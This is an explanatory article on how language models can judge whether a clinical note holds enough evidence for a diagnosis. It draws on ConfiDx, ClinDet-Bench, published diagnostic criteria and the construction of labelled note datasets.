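# Confident diagnosis or insufficient evidence: how language models can tell the two apart, and how to test whether they do

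## What a model must decide besides naming the disease

Medical diagnosis means finding the disease that explains a patient's symptoms. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can do part of this work. Given a patient's written record, they name a disease, usually with reasons. But the record may not contain enough evidence to establish that disease, and a doctor who reads the answer needs to know whether it does. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a task that includes both naming the disease and judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and introduces ConfiDx, a family of models trained to perform it.

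### From symptoms to a working diagnosis

In *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a US National Academies committee described diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, integrate it, interpret it and then gather more. The patient's account usually comes first, followed by a physical examination and tests such as blood tests and scans. Clinicians typically consider several explanations from early on, and they refine this list, called the differential diagnosis, as results arrive. The working diagnosis is what they act on for the time being, and it may be a single disease or still a list. The committee wanted clinicians to share it with the patient and explain how uncertain it is.

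Zhou and colleagues give the example of a patient in intensive care with chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue. She has no definitive findings from coronary angiography, an X-ray that shows whether the arteries feeding the heart are blocked. Suppose her blood level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, has also risen.

Two diseases fit. In a myocardial infarction, or heart attack, heart muscle dies from lack of blood, most often because a clot has formed in a coronary artery. Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, also called Takotsubo syndrome, is a temporary weakening of the heart's main pumping chamber that often follows emotional shock or acute illness. *International Expert Consensus Document on Takotsubo Syndrome (Part I)* traces the name to a report on five Japanese patients. The first was a 64-year-old woman treated in Hiroshima in 1983. She had the chest pain and electrocardiogram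 (ECG) of a heart attack, but her coronary arteries were normal. Her heart had ballooned into the shape of a *takotsubo*, a Japanese octopus trap, and two weeks later it was moving normally again.

Doctors have no reliable way to tell Takotsubo syndrome from a heart attack at the bedside. Mahmud, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) report in *Takotsubo syndrome* that troponin often rises only modestly considering how badly the heart is pumping, and that the ECG tends to show fewer of the marks that a large heart attack leaves. Neither pattern is specific enough to decide an individual case, and most patients still need angiography.

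### The likeliest disease and the proof of it

This patient is more likely to have a heart attack than Takotsubo. Ghadri and colleagues estimate that Takotsubo accounts for 1–3% of patients who arrive with a suspected heart attack of the type that raises the ST segment, part of the ECG trace, and 5–6% of the women among them. A model that answered "heart attack" for every such patient would rarely be wrong because of Takotsubo, but it would not have established what this patient has.

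*Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement of four cardiology societies, distinguishes "likely" heart attacks from "confirmed" ones. A spontaneous heart attack is "likely" when troponin changes in the characteristic way and the patient has either symptoms of poor blood supply to the heart muscle or matching ECG changes. It is "confirmed" when imaging also shows an acute fault in a coronary artery, or a new area of heart wall that has died or stopped moving properly in a pattern that fits a lack of blood. The patient with chest pain has a likely but unconfirmed heart attack. The distinction matters in practice because imaging reveals a different diagnosis in about 1 in 20 patients with acute heart muscle injury but no ST elevation.

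Mills and colleagues make an exception when imaging is unavailable or inappropriate, allowing doctors to make a final diagnosis from blood tests, ECG and symptoms alone. So whether the evidence is insufficient without an angiogram depends on the exact wording of a published rule and on the patient's circumstances.

Diagnostic criteria are rules that state which combinations of findings establish a disease. Zhou and colleagues call a diagnosis confident when evidence in the record meets these criteria. The evidence is insufficient when missing, ambiguous or inconclusive findings leave it unclear whether the criteria are met. They call a note that contains the required findings evidence-complete, and one that lacks some of them evidence-incomplete.

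The most likely disease can change without changing whether the evidence is sufficient, and vice versa. If an angiogram shows a fresh clot in the patient's coronary artery, the answer is still "heart attack", but the evidence is now sufficient. Suppose instead that she has had no angiogram, her pain began an hour after a bereavement, she has a psychiatric illness, and her ECG shows a prolonged QT interval, a sign of delayed electrical recovery in the heart. Each of these raises her score on InterTAK, a points system for estimating the probability of Takotsubo early on. Takotsubo may now be the most likely disease, but her record is as incomplete as before because, according to Mahmud and colleagues, the score does not replace imaging.

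### From a note to four answers

A model works from a clinical note and never sees the patient. A typical hospital note gives the patient's age and sex, the history of the present illness, earlier illnesses, physical examination findings, and the results of blood tests and scans. The notes that Zhou and colleagues drew from a Boston hospital averaged 1,640 words, and those from Minnesota averaged 955. Much of the text may concern old illnesses irrelevant to the present one.

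Gaps in patient information are also common. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information, and a study of psychiatric emergencies in which nearly 48% of cases lacked a sufficient physical examination.

The user gives the model the note and an instruction, such as to state the most likely diagnosis. The model then computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It writes "acute myocardial infarction" because those words are a probable continuation, given the note and its training. The model compares the note with the criteria for that disease only if the user asks for the comparison or training has taught the model to make it.

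Zhou and colleagues asked for it explicitly and split the work into four subtasks. For the patient with chest pain, good answers would be roughly as follows.

| Subtask | Question | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Disease diagnosis | Which disease is most likely? | Acute myocardial infarction |
| Diagnostic explanation | Which findings support it? | Chest pain, breathlessness, a rise in troponin |
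| Uncertainty recognition | Does the evidence meet the criteria? | No |
| Uncertainty explanation | What is missing? | Imaging of the coronary arteries or the heart wall; Takotsubo remains possible |

The later answers depend on the first. Criteria differ from disease to disease, so a model that names the wrong disease then checks the wrong criteria. Zhou and colleagues offer this as one reason why off-the-shelf models (those used as released, without further training for the task) so often fail to notice incomplete evidence.

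The fourth answer is the one a doctor can act on, because it points to the next test or question. In one case, the most likely disease was acute liver failure, whose criteria require that the patient have no history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The note did not meet that condition. ConfiDx flagged the diagnosis as uncertain and explained why, whereas the off-the-shelf version of the same model named the wrong disease. The patient might instead have had long-standing cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened, which needs different treatment.

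### Two ways to be wrong

A model makes a premature judgment when it gives a definite answer although the evidence does not settle the question. It makes an unnecessary abstention when it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by choosing "unable to determine", although the available evidence does settle the question. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), a test built on clinical scoring rules, measured both errors.

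Suppose the model reports a heart attack as established, but the patient has Takotsubo. If she goes into shock, her doctors may give her the adrenaline-like drugs commonly used to strengthen a failing heartbeat. Mahmud and colleagues warn that in Takotsubo these drugs may worsen the injury to the heart muscle. In some patients the heart's abnormal movement also obstructs blood flow out of the main chamber, and then nitrates and heavy use of diuretics, both ordinary heart drugs, become dangerous too. The reverse mistake, settling on Takotsubo when the patient is having a heart attack, can leave an artery blocked while heart muscle dies.

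Unnecessary abstention usually does its damage more slowly. Suppose the note does contain an angiogram with a fresh clot, but the model still answers "unable to determine" because nobody has done an MRI scan of the heart. Under Mills and colleagues' definition, the clot is enough to confirm the diagnosis. The patient waits for a scan she does not need, which may delay her treatment. Watanabe and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of abstention missed this error because they were designed on the assumption that a model should abstain whenever any information is missing.

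Balogh, Miller and Ball (2015), who edited the National Academies report, count both inaccurate and delayed diagnoses as diagnostic errors, and think most people will probably experience at least one such error in their lifetime.

The harm done by abstaining also depends on what else the model says. In *ClinDet-Bench* the model picks "met", "not met" or "unable to determine", so abstaining replaces an answer. A ConfiDx model still names the most likely disease and adds a warning that the evidence is insufficient. Doctors often have to act before they have proof. Mills and colleagues note that when the ECG shows ST elevation in one region of the heart, an artery is generally blocked and the patient needs blood flow restored immediately. A bare "unable to determine" is close to useless to a doctor in that position, who could act on "probably a heart attack, not yet confirmed".

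People make a related mistake, known in medicine as premature closure, when they accept one explanation early and give the others too little thought. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, had 58 fourth-year medical students diagnose 12 written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous but misleading detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average accuracy was 0.27 in cases without the detail and 0.11 in cases that began with it. They also read the cases that began with it faster, spending 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. The instructions, which told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often right, may have enlarged the effect. This mistake only partly resembles premature judgment in models, because each case had a confirmed diagnosis and the students gave too little attention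 to evidence they had, while a model that judges prematurely fails to notice that evidence is missing.

### Missing from the record, from the model, or from the science

"Uncertain" can describe three different situations, and only one of them is insufficient evidence in the sense defined above. In that situation, the record is missing information that a doctor can get. The patient with chest pain, for example, has had no angiogram, and a doctor can order one.

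The missing information can also be medical knowledge that the model lacks. The fifth definition of myocardial infarction appeared in August 2026 and replaced the 2018 version. A model whose training text ends earlier lacks the new criteria unless someone supplies them, and may apply the old ones even to a complete note. Under the 2018 version, doctors frequently relied on symptoms or ECG signs alone to diagnose a heart attack brought on by another acute illness. The new criteria call for confirming the diagnosis with imaging wherever feasible and appropriate. Giving the model the current criteria might fix this problem, but ordering tests for the patient would not.

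Watanabe and colleagues asked each model to explain 16 clinical scoring rules, had a physician check the explanations, and then tested the model only on the rules it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules could not explain its errors. OpenAI's o3-pro, a model from 2025, explained all 16 and made no mistakes on cases with complete information. When missing items left the answer open, it said so in only 34% of cases, or 47% when the instruction encouraged it to say if it was uncertain.

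Finally, experts may disagree about the criteria for a disease. Research groups have published competing criteria for Takotsubo since 2003, and in 2018 Ghadri and colleagues still found no worldwide consensus. Most of the earlier criteria excluded patients with phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour that can release large amounts of stress hormones and produce the same heart findings. Ghadri and colleagues proposed the InterTAK criteria as a replacement, and these include the tumour as a possible trigger. A patient with the tumour and a complete record can therefore meet one published set of criteria for Takotsubo and not another, and no further test will resolve the disagreement. Anyone who wants to label her note evidence-complete or evidence-incomplete has to choose a set of criteria first.

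## Defining insufficient evidence against clinical criteria

After choosing a set of criteria, a researcher has to turn it into a rule that two people could apply to the same note and get the same result. Published criteria are rarely written that way, and they often leave open what to conclude when nobody has checked for one of the findings.

### Present, absent or unrecorded

A checkable rule gives each finding one of three values. A finding is present if it is documented in the note, and absent if the note documents that the patient does not have it. Any other finding is unrecorded, including one with an ambiguous or inconclusive result.

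The rule as a whole also has three possible outcomes. If the patient would meet the criteria whatever the unrecorded findings turned out to be, the outcome is "met". If no possible findings would meet the criteria, the disease is ruled out under that rule. If the answer depends on the unrecorded findings, the outcome is "undetermined", and the record holds insufficient evidence.

Simple rules give the outcome without listing every combination of values the unrecorded findings could take. If the criteria require every finding on a list, one absent finding rules the disease out, however many others are unrecorded. If any one finding is enough, a single present finding meets the criteria. If the criteria require at least k findings from a list, the outcome depends on the number present (p) and the number unrecorded (u). It is "met" if p ≥ k, "ruled out" if p + u < k, and "undetermined" otherwise.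 Suppose a disease requires three findings out of five. If a patient has two present, two absent and one unrecorded, the outcome is undetermined. If one is present, three are absent and one is unrecorded, the disease is ruled out, because the unrecorded finding could raise the count only to two.

Real criteria often combine several such parts. Johnson, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *The American College of Rheumatology Updated Recommended Methods*, describe four kinds of criterion used in diseases of the joints and immune system. An entry criterion must be present before the others count. For lupus, it is a positive blood test for antibodies against the body's own cell nuclei. A sufficient criterion settles the question alone, as urate crystals do for gout. The other two kinds are additive criteria, which carry points, and exclusion criteria. Information missing from the note affects each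 kind differently.

| Kind of criterion | If present | If absent | If unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Check the rest | Ruled out | Cannot be met yet |
| Exclusion | Ruled out | Check the rest | Cannot be met yet |
| Sufficient | Met | Check the rest | Other criteria may still settle it |
| Additive | Add its points | Add nothing | Try both |

Vaccine safety researchers already sort patients this way. Investigators in different countries need to agree on what counts as a case of an illness that follows vaccination, such as pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The Brighton Collaboration, founded in 2001, publishes case definitions for this purpose. Levels 1 to 3 mean the patient meets the definition, with level 1 the most certain. Level 4 means there is too little information to confirm a case, and level 5 means the patient is not a case.

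*Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* (Sintayehu, Shaum and colleagues, 2024) reports how the levels worked over a year at Ethiopia's largest referral hospital. Of 203 patients, 187 reached levels 1 to 3, nine were not cases, and seven stayed at level 4. The doctors could say what was missing for each of the seven. Two patients with suspected pericarditis had no known chest X-ray or ECG findings, and the doctors did not know whether one patient's seizure had moved the limbs on both sides.

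Other gaps did not affect whether doctors could classify a patient. Eleven patients had suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and ten of them had no spinal fluid result. The doctors could still classify all eleven because level 2 of the definition accepts nerve tests in place of a spinal fluid result. Only level 1 requires both, and no patient reached that level.

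Ruling out a case requires evidence against it, not just missing information. *Definitions and Application of Terms for Vaccine Pharmacovigilance*, a report by the World Health Organization and a partner body, allows investigators to reject a case if the patient meets an exclusion criterion or if a test for a necessary finding comes back negative. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a critique that quotes the passage, objects that rejected events then disappear from the safety data. This objection concerns what happens to the records after rejection, so it does not undermine the logic of the rule.

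### Three patients with high blood sugar

Diabetes is a good disease to practise on, because its criteria are written for diagnosis and consist mostly of numbers. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets these thresholds for people who are not pregnant:

- HbA1c of at least 6.5%. This test measures how much glucose has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, and reflects blood sugar over the past two to three months.
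- Fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L), after at least eight hours without calories.
- Glucose of at least 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) two hours after a drink containing 75 g of glucose.
- Glucose of at least 200 mg/dL at any time of day, in someone with classic symptoms of high blood sugar or a hyperglycaemic crisis, a dangerous complication of very high blood sugar.

Unless the high blood sugar is unequivocal, the first three routes need two abnormal results. These may come from different tests, even on the same day, or from the same test on two occasions. The fourth route needs only one blood test.

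| Patient | In the note | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | No symptoms; HbA1c 7.0%; no second test | Undetermined |
| B | No symptoms; HbA1c 7.0%, then 6.8% | Met |
| C | Heavy urination, thirst, unexplained weight loss; random glucose 260 mg/dL; no HbA1c | Met |

Patients A and C have each had one blood test, but only C's record is complete, so a model that judged completeness by the number of tests would get one of them wrong. Patient B's numbers come from the association's example of a confirmed diagnosis.

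Suppose patient A now has a fasting glucose of 118 mg/dL. This is below the threshold but does not rule out diabetes. When results conflict, the association advises repeating the abnormal test. If her HbA1c is again 6.5% or higher, she has diabetes despite the fasting result.

A repeat HbA1c of 6.3% makes the case harder. The association bases the diagnosis on the confirmatory test, so diabetes remains unconfirmed. But she has not had the glucose drink test, which identifies more people with diabetes than the other two, and a high result would give her a second abnormal test. Applied strictly, the fill-in-the-blanks rule would leave her undetermined until she has had every test, so whoever writes the rule needs to say when normal results are enough to count as a "no". A "no" may also be temporary, since the association recommends retesting people close to the threshold after three to six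 months.

A number in the note can also count as unrecorded if the test is unreliable for that patient. HbA1c depends on how long red blood cells live, so it can mislead in people with anaemia, in pregnancy or during kidney dialysis. The association cites a genetic variant, carried by 11% of Black people in the United States, that lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 percentage points in men. A reading of 6.0% in a man with the variant could correspond to 6.8% without it, which is above the diagnostic threshold. For people with the enzyme deficiency this variant causes, the association recommends diagnosing from glucose instead.

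Some of the wording still needs interpretation. The association gives heavy urination, thirst and unexplained weight loss as examples of classic symptoms without saying whether one is enough. Descriptions of the symptoms also vary. A reader has to match Zhou and colleagues' example, a "10-month history of polyuria with a 15 kg decrease in body weight", to two items on the list. Two labellers can agree on the rule and still disagree about a borderline phrase, so the rule has to come with written decisions about such phrases.

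Whether a note contains enough evidence also depends on how specific the diagnosis is. Patient C's note establishes diabetes but not which type, so it is incomplete for a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes. Zhou and colleagues used the association's criteria for type 1, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. According to the association, doctors cannot clearly classify some people as type 1 or type 2 at the time of diagnosis, and misdiagnosis can occur in up to 40% of adults with new type 1 diabetes. In some adults who take insulin, a test of how much insulin the body still makes helps determine the type only after three years.

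### Point scores and the range of possible totals

Many clinical rules add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Watanabe and colleagues used such rules in ClinDet-Bench because the right answer follows from arithmetic. Let S_min be the total if every missing item turns out to score as low as possible, S_max the total if every missing item scores as high as possible, and T the threshold. Then:

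- if S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion;
- if S_max < T, the patient does not meet it;
- if S_min < T ≤ S_max, the answer is undetermined.

This is the fill-in-the-blanks test again. Every possible total lies between the two extremes, so checking the extremes is enough.

CHADS2 scores the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). A total of 2 or more means high risk. Additive diagnostic criteria work the same way, although CHADS2 predicts a future event rather than diagnosing a disease.

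One of the patients in ClinDet-Bench is a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation who has had a stroke. His description does not mention heart failure, diabetes or a history of high blood pressure. The stroke gives him 2 points and his age gives him none, so his lowest possible score, S_min, is 2. The three missing items could add 3 points, so his highest possible score, S_max, is 5. (Watanabe and colleagues print the range as 3–5, but their point values give 2–5.) S_min already reaches the high-risk threshold, so he is at high risk whether or not he has any of the three conditions.

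If the description omits the stroke, S_min drops to 0, while S_max is still 5 because he might have had a stroke that nobody mentioned. The threshold lies inside this range, so the answer is undetermined. The range also allows for a history of high blood pressure, because the one normal reading in his description (132/76) does not rule it out.

The same arithmetic can be used to choose the next question, which here is whether he has had a stroke. If he says yes, the answer is "met" and no other question matters. Otherwise, the range narrows to 0–3 and the answer is still open. Ruling out any two of heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes would then lower S_max to 1 and settle it. A model that did this calculation could name the most useful missing fact, which would help a doctor more than a list of everything missing.

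The test counts every possible value of the missing results, however unlikely. Another ClinDet-Bench patient is a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and 3 points mean severe disease. His four recorded items all score 0. His calcium, urea, albumin and LDH (an enzyme released by damaged tissue) are missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4, and the correct answer is "unable to determine". Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered "not met", reasoning that three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal for him to reach 3 points.

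That reasoning has some merit, but it wrongly assumes that a sick patient's blood results are independent of each other. If they were, and each missing result had a 10% chance of being abnormal, the chance of at least three abnormal results would be about 0.4%. But someone whose organs are starting to fail is likely to have several abnormal values at once, and the score is meant for identifying such patients. Whether to act on a small probability is also a separate question from whether anyone has calculated the score, and a model that reports "not met" has not answered the question it was given.

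### When the missing finding is a "no"

In Zhou and colleagues' acute liver failure case, the criteria required "no prior history of cirrhosis". Suppose the note satisfies all the other conditions. If the doctor wrote that the patient had no history of cirrhosis, the criteria are met. If the doctor wrote that the patient had cirrhosis, the criteria rule out acute liver failure. If the doctor wrote nothing about cirrhosis, the outcome is undetermined.

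Zhou and colleagues call this criterion "unmet", which could mean either that the record shows cirrhosis or that the history is missing. They still treat acute liver failure as the most likely diagnosis, which makes sense only if the history is missing. Using separate labels for "absent" and "unrecorded" removes the ambiguity.

Treating a finding as absent because the doctor would presumably have mentioned it can make a reader too cautious or too quick to diagnose, depending on the criterion. A reader who assumes that a patient has no thirst or weight loss because the note mentions neither will ask for a second blood test before diagnosing diabetes, which is a cautious mistake. Cirrhosis, however, is an exclusion criterion for acute liver failure, so a reader who assumes it is absent because the note doesn't mention it will declare acute liver failure established prematurely.

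Requiring an explicit denial also causes problems. No doctor writes down every disease a patient does not have, so labellers would mark many notes incomplete for any disease with a long list of exclusions. A reasonable compromise might be to accept either a general statement, such as "previously healthy", or a detailed list of past illnesses that does not include cirrhosis. Labellers have to write down whichever policy they adopt and apply it to every note, because it changes the labels. ClinDet-Bench avoids most of the problem by using invented cases that describe each included item unambiguously.

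Public health agencies give cases with insufficient evidence their own category. When children in several countries developed unexplained hepatitis in 2022, the World Health Organization's case definition excluded those with hepatitis A to E. *Acute hepatitis of unknown origin in children* describes how a child who met the other criteria but was still awaiting virus results was labelled "pending classification", while a child with another explanation was "discarded". According to *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*, German disease surveillance similarly separates people with a positive laboratory test who do not meet the clinical criteria from those whose symptoms are unknown.

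### ConfiDx's definition and three alternatives

Zhou and colleagues consider a confident diagnosis a form of evidence-based diagnosis, which follows established criteria and uses the patient's clinical information. When labelling, they used the criteria as a proxy for whether the evidence was sufficient, and used only two labels.

Two labels were enough for these notes, since every note came from a patient whose hospital diagnosis was the disease in question. A model used in a clinic will also be given records that rule out the disease it first suggested. It needs the third outcome for these cases, because the next step depends on whether the disease has been ruled out or not yet checked for.

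Doctors usually use "uncertainty" to describe their own state of mind rather than whether the evidence meets clinical criteria. Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. They proposed defining it as a clinician's subjective perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. On this view, uncertainty depends on the doctor's training, experience and tolerance of risk, and it changes over time. Researchers have measured it by asking doctors to rate their certainty from 0 to 100, or by looking for signs of it in records, such as more than three specialist consultations or a diagnosis code that names only a symptom.

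Another option is to use the probability that the patient has the disease. The measures that Bhise and colleagues collected include one from a 2008 survey by Green, who counted a physician's estimate as uncertain if it was above 20% and below 80%, and as certain otherwise.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define sufficiency by how often a particular model gets the answer right. They give the model a question and some of the evidence, sample its answers repeatedly, and use the proportion that are correct as the measure of sufficiency. Because models differ in background knowledge, the same evidence can be sufficient for one and insufficient for another. They object to a yes-or-no label on the record because it treats all partly complete records alike, although with some the question can still be answered from background knowledge, while others lack the one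 fact that matters.

These definitions can give very different results for Patient A, who has a single HbA1c of 7.0%. Suppose that 85 of every 100 patients like her in this clinic turn out to have diabetes on a second test, and that she is one of the 85. Suppose also that one model always answers "diabetes" for this record and another always answers "prediabetes", the range just below the diabetes threshold.

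| Definition | Is the evidence sufficient? | What could change the answer without new findings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic criteria | No, a second result is missing | New criteria |
| Clinician's perception | Depends on the clinician | A different clinician |
| Probability of disease, with Green's cut-offs | Yes, 85% is above 80% | A different cut-off or patient population |
| Model's success rate | Yes for the first model, no for the second | A different model |

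In the last row, the success rate for one patient depends partly on what disease she really has, which is not in her record. If she were one of the 15 patients without diabetes, the first model would always be wrong about her, and its success rate would fall from 100% to 0% although her record was the same. A model cannot use the record to tell these patients apart, so the best it can do is learn the average, 85%.

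The criteria have a clear advantage for labelling notes because two people applying the same rule to the same record should reach the same label, and they can point to the missing finding. The other definitions suit other purposes. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs the probability of disease, since waiting for complete criteria can be dangerous. A developer deciding whether a model should answer or ask for another test needs to know how often that model is right. Bhise and colleagues' definition may best predict what doctors will do, because a doctor who feels unsure may order more tests whether or not the patient meets the criteria.

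The criteria also lose information, because they label both Patient A, who lacks one result, and a patient who has had no tests as undetermined. Listing the missing findings alongside the label recovers some of this information, but does not show how likely the disease is.

### Diseases without usable criteria

Everything so far depends on good diagnostic criteria, which many diseases lack. Zhou and colleagues excluded diseases without clear criteria, diseases with fewer than two rules, and diseases that were not the primary diagnosis in any selected note, which left 18 disease types in endocrinology, cardiology and hepatology. Their results are therefore little guide to how the definition would work for an illness that doctors recognise mainly by experience.

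Some illnesses have criteria but no test that could show whether the criteria are right. The National Academies' *Beyond Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (2015) gives the example of acute rheumatic fever, which can follow a streptococcal infection. No single symptom, sign or test identifies it, so doctors use the Jones criteria, which combine evidence of the infection with major and minor findings. Coggon and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing case definitions in the absence of a diagnostic gold standard*, argue that such definitions should be judged by how usefully they group people whose illnesses have the same causes, or the same outcomes and response to treatment. The best definition can therefore vary with its purpose, so a rule that works well for choosing a treatment might be wrong for counting cases.

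A model can still check a record against criteria like these, but the result shows only whether the patient fits a category that doctors have found useful. The model's answer should not suggest more than that. If no accepted criteria exist, the model should give the likely diagnosis and state that there are no criteria to check it against. Labelling such a note "evidence-incomplete" would wrongly suggest that another test could complete the evidence.

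### Criteria written for research

Many published criteria are classification criteria, which researchers use to select a group of people who clearly have the same disease. Diagnostic criteria are meant to identify the disease in an individual, including someone with an unusual form of it. Johnson and colleagues explain that classification criteria are usually designed to exclude people without the disease, even if that means missing some who have it. The American College of Rheumatology does not support using classification criteria for diagnosis, which it leaves to the doctor's judgment because of rare, partial and overlapping forms of disease. According to its *Criteria* page, the college once endorsed diagnostic criteria as well but no longer does.

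In practice, classification and diagnosis overlap. June and Aggarwal (2014), in *The use and abuse of diagnostic/classification criteria*, note that doctors commonly use classification criteria in the clinic, although they may not be appropriate there. *SLE classification criteria* describes the lupus criteria as "quasi diagnostic" in use, "whether we like it or not". Yazici (2011), in *Thoughts after a Broken Ankle*, questions the distinction itself, arguing that diagnosing is classifying one patient at a time.

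Yazici has a point about the logic, since both tasks sort patients by their findings. But the setting still matters, because meeting the criteria is weaker evidence of a disease where that disease is rarer. *Misdiagnosis of Rheumatoid Arthritis in a Long-Term Cohort of Early Arthritis* reports that 82% of people with early rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, meet the 2010 classification criteria (the sensitivity), and 61% of people without it do not (the specificity). In a specialist study of 100 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, about 41 of those 50 would meet the criteria, and so would about 20 of the others. Roughly two in three patients who meet them would therefore have the disease. If the criteria perform equally well in a general clinic where only 10 of 100 patients have the disease, about 8 of those 10 would meet them, along with about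 35 of the other 90. Fewer than one in five patients who meet them would then have rheumatoid arthritis.

A model that marked all 43 of those patients "confident diagnosis" would be following the rule but would be wrong about most of them. The simplest remedy is to use criteria written for diagnosis, such as the diabetes thresholds, and to check who wrote a rule and why before labelling notes with it. Where only classification criteria exist, the label "meets the 2010 classification criteria" is accurate and a doctor can weigh it, whereas "confirmed rheumatoid arthritis" may be false.

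### Patients who fall short and records that fit two diseases

The same figures imply that 18% of people with early rheumatoid arthritis do not meet the 2010 criteria. *MRI in axial spondyloarthritis* reports similar figures for that disease, an inflammatory disease of the spine. About 20% of people who meet the classification criteria do not have the disease, and about 20% of people with the disease do not meet the criteria. Patients who have a disease but do not meet its criteria may have complete records, and another test would not necessarily help. Reporting the disease as "ruled out" would be false if a doctor took it to mean that the patient is healthy.

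This problem mostly doesn't arise for diabetes, because high blood sugar is part of what the disease is. Rheumatoid arthritis has no such gold standard, and its criteria only approximate a disease that experts recognise in other ways. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing new criteria against, for example, the judgments of three or more independent experts. They want those experts to be separate from the people who wrote the criteria, because earlier criteria often did well on their developers' own patients and poorly on others. So for diseases of this kind, the criterion-based definition still depends on clinical judgments that experts made earlier about other patients.

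"Criteria not met" is therefore a safer phrase than "ruled out" when the criteria only approximate the disease. Graded criteria, such as the Brighton levels and the distinction between likely and confirmed heart attacks, also help because they have a category for patients whose evidence is good but falls short of the strictest standard. A model using graded criteria could report which grade the record reaches instead of treating all evidence below the top grade as equally uncertain.

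The criteria can also be too broad, so that one record fits two diseases. Some rules handle this with exclusions. Johnson and colleagues cite the lupus criteria, under which a fever does not count towards lupus if an infection explains it better. Other rules add a separate category. *Different Chronic Disorders That Fall within the Term Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis* summarises a 1997 classification of chronic arthritis in children, which places a child who fits more than one type, or none, under "undifferentiated".

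Most criteria have no such provision, and a model that checks only the criteria for the disease it has named will miss the conflict. Zhou and colleagues describe a case report in which the note most resembled primary biliary cholangitis, a disease of the small bile ducts, but could also have indicated autoimmune hepatitis. The note did not meet the criteria for primary biliary cholangitis, so checking that one set was enough to reveal the uncertainty. If the note had met both sets, checking one would have produced a confident diagnosis. A stricter definition would require the record to meet the criteria for the named disease and for no incompatible disease. It would rule out only incompatible diseases because a patient can have, for example, both diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, and both diagnoses can then be confident.

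## Building a labelled set of complete and incomplete patient notes

Testing whether a model notices missing evidence requires notes already labelled as complete or incomplete. Hospital records don't have these labels, so Zhou and colleagues created them by marking the evidence for a disease in real hospital notes, then deleting some of it to make incomplete versions. This method produces thousands of examples with little effort, but each step can introduce labels that are wrong or that a model can guess without weighing the evidence.

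### Choosing the diseases and dividing the notes

Most of the notes came from MIMIC-IV, a research database covering nearly 300,000 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The rest came from UMN-CDR, a private database of about 400,000 patients at the University of Minnesota's medical centre. Zhou and colleagues drew their 18 diseases from ICD-10-CM, the US system of diagnosis codes.

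Six diseases with few notes form a separate test set, MIMIC-U, used to see how a model handles diseases absent from its training. The other 12 form the main set, called MIMIC. The Minnesota notes cover the same diseases as the main set except acute liver failure.

| | MIMIC | MIMIC-U | UMN-CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 24,367 | 409 | 908 |
| Evidence-incomplete notes | 12,183 | 204 | 454 |
| Diseases | 12 | 6 | 11 |
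| Average marked findings per note | 3.15 | 3.71 | 3.36 |
| Use | Training and testing | Testing only | Testing only |

Half the notes in each set are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues randomly split the main set into 17,057 notes for training, 2,436 for checking progress during training and 4,874 for the final test.

Both extra tests have possible confounds. The held-out diseases average only 68 notes each, and Zhou and colleagues chose them because their notes were scarce, so they may differ from the other 12 in ways besides being new to the model. In the Minnesota set, no disease has more than 100 notes, whereas the main set averages about 2,000 per disease. A model's scores at the two hospitals may therefore differ partly because the mix of diseases differs.

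A random split can also put related notes in both the training and test sets. One patient may have several hospital stays, and a model trained on notes from one stay could recognise the patient in notes from another. The usual remedy is to split by patient, but Zhou and colleagues mention only a random split that keeps the balance of labels. It would be worse if the training set held the complete version of a note and the test set held its masked version, because the model could then spot the gap by remembering the original. This probably did not happen often, if at all. Both 24,367 and 409 are odd, and in each case the number of incomplete notes is half, rounded down, as one would expect if Zhou and colleagues masked half the notes and left the others alone instead of keeping two versions of each.

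The criteria, collected by hand from professional guidelines, also go out of date. The heart attack criteria come from the 2018 definition, which was published after doctors had written most of the Boston notes. Anyone reusing the dataset would have to relabel the heart attack notes that lack imaging, because some of those labelled complete would now describe only a "likely" heart attack.

### What a diagnosis code establishes

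Many hospital databases include diagnosis codes, which can serve as ready-made labels. In MIMIC, trained staff read the signed notes and assign the codes for billing when the patient leaves hospital, according to the database's documentation page *diagnoses_icd*. Zhou and colleagues used codes to list the diseases, but they don't specify in their main text whether each note's reference diagnosis came from its code or from the doctor's own words.

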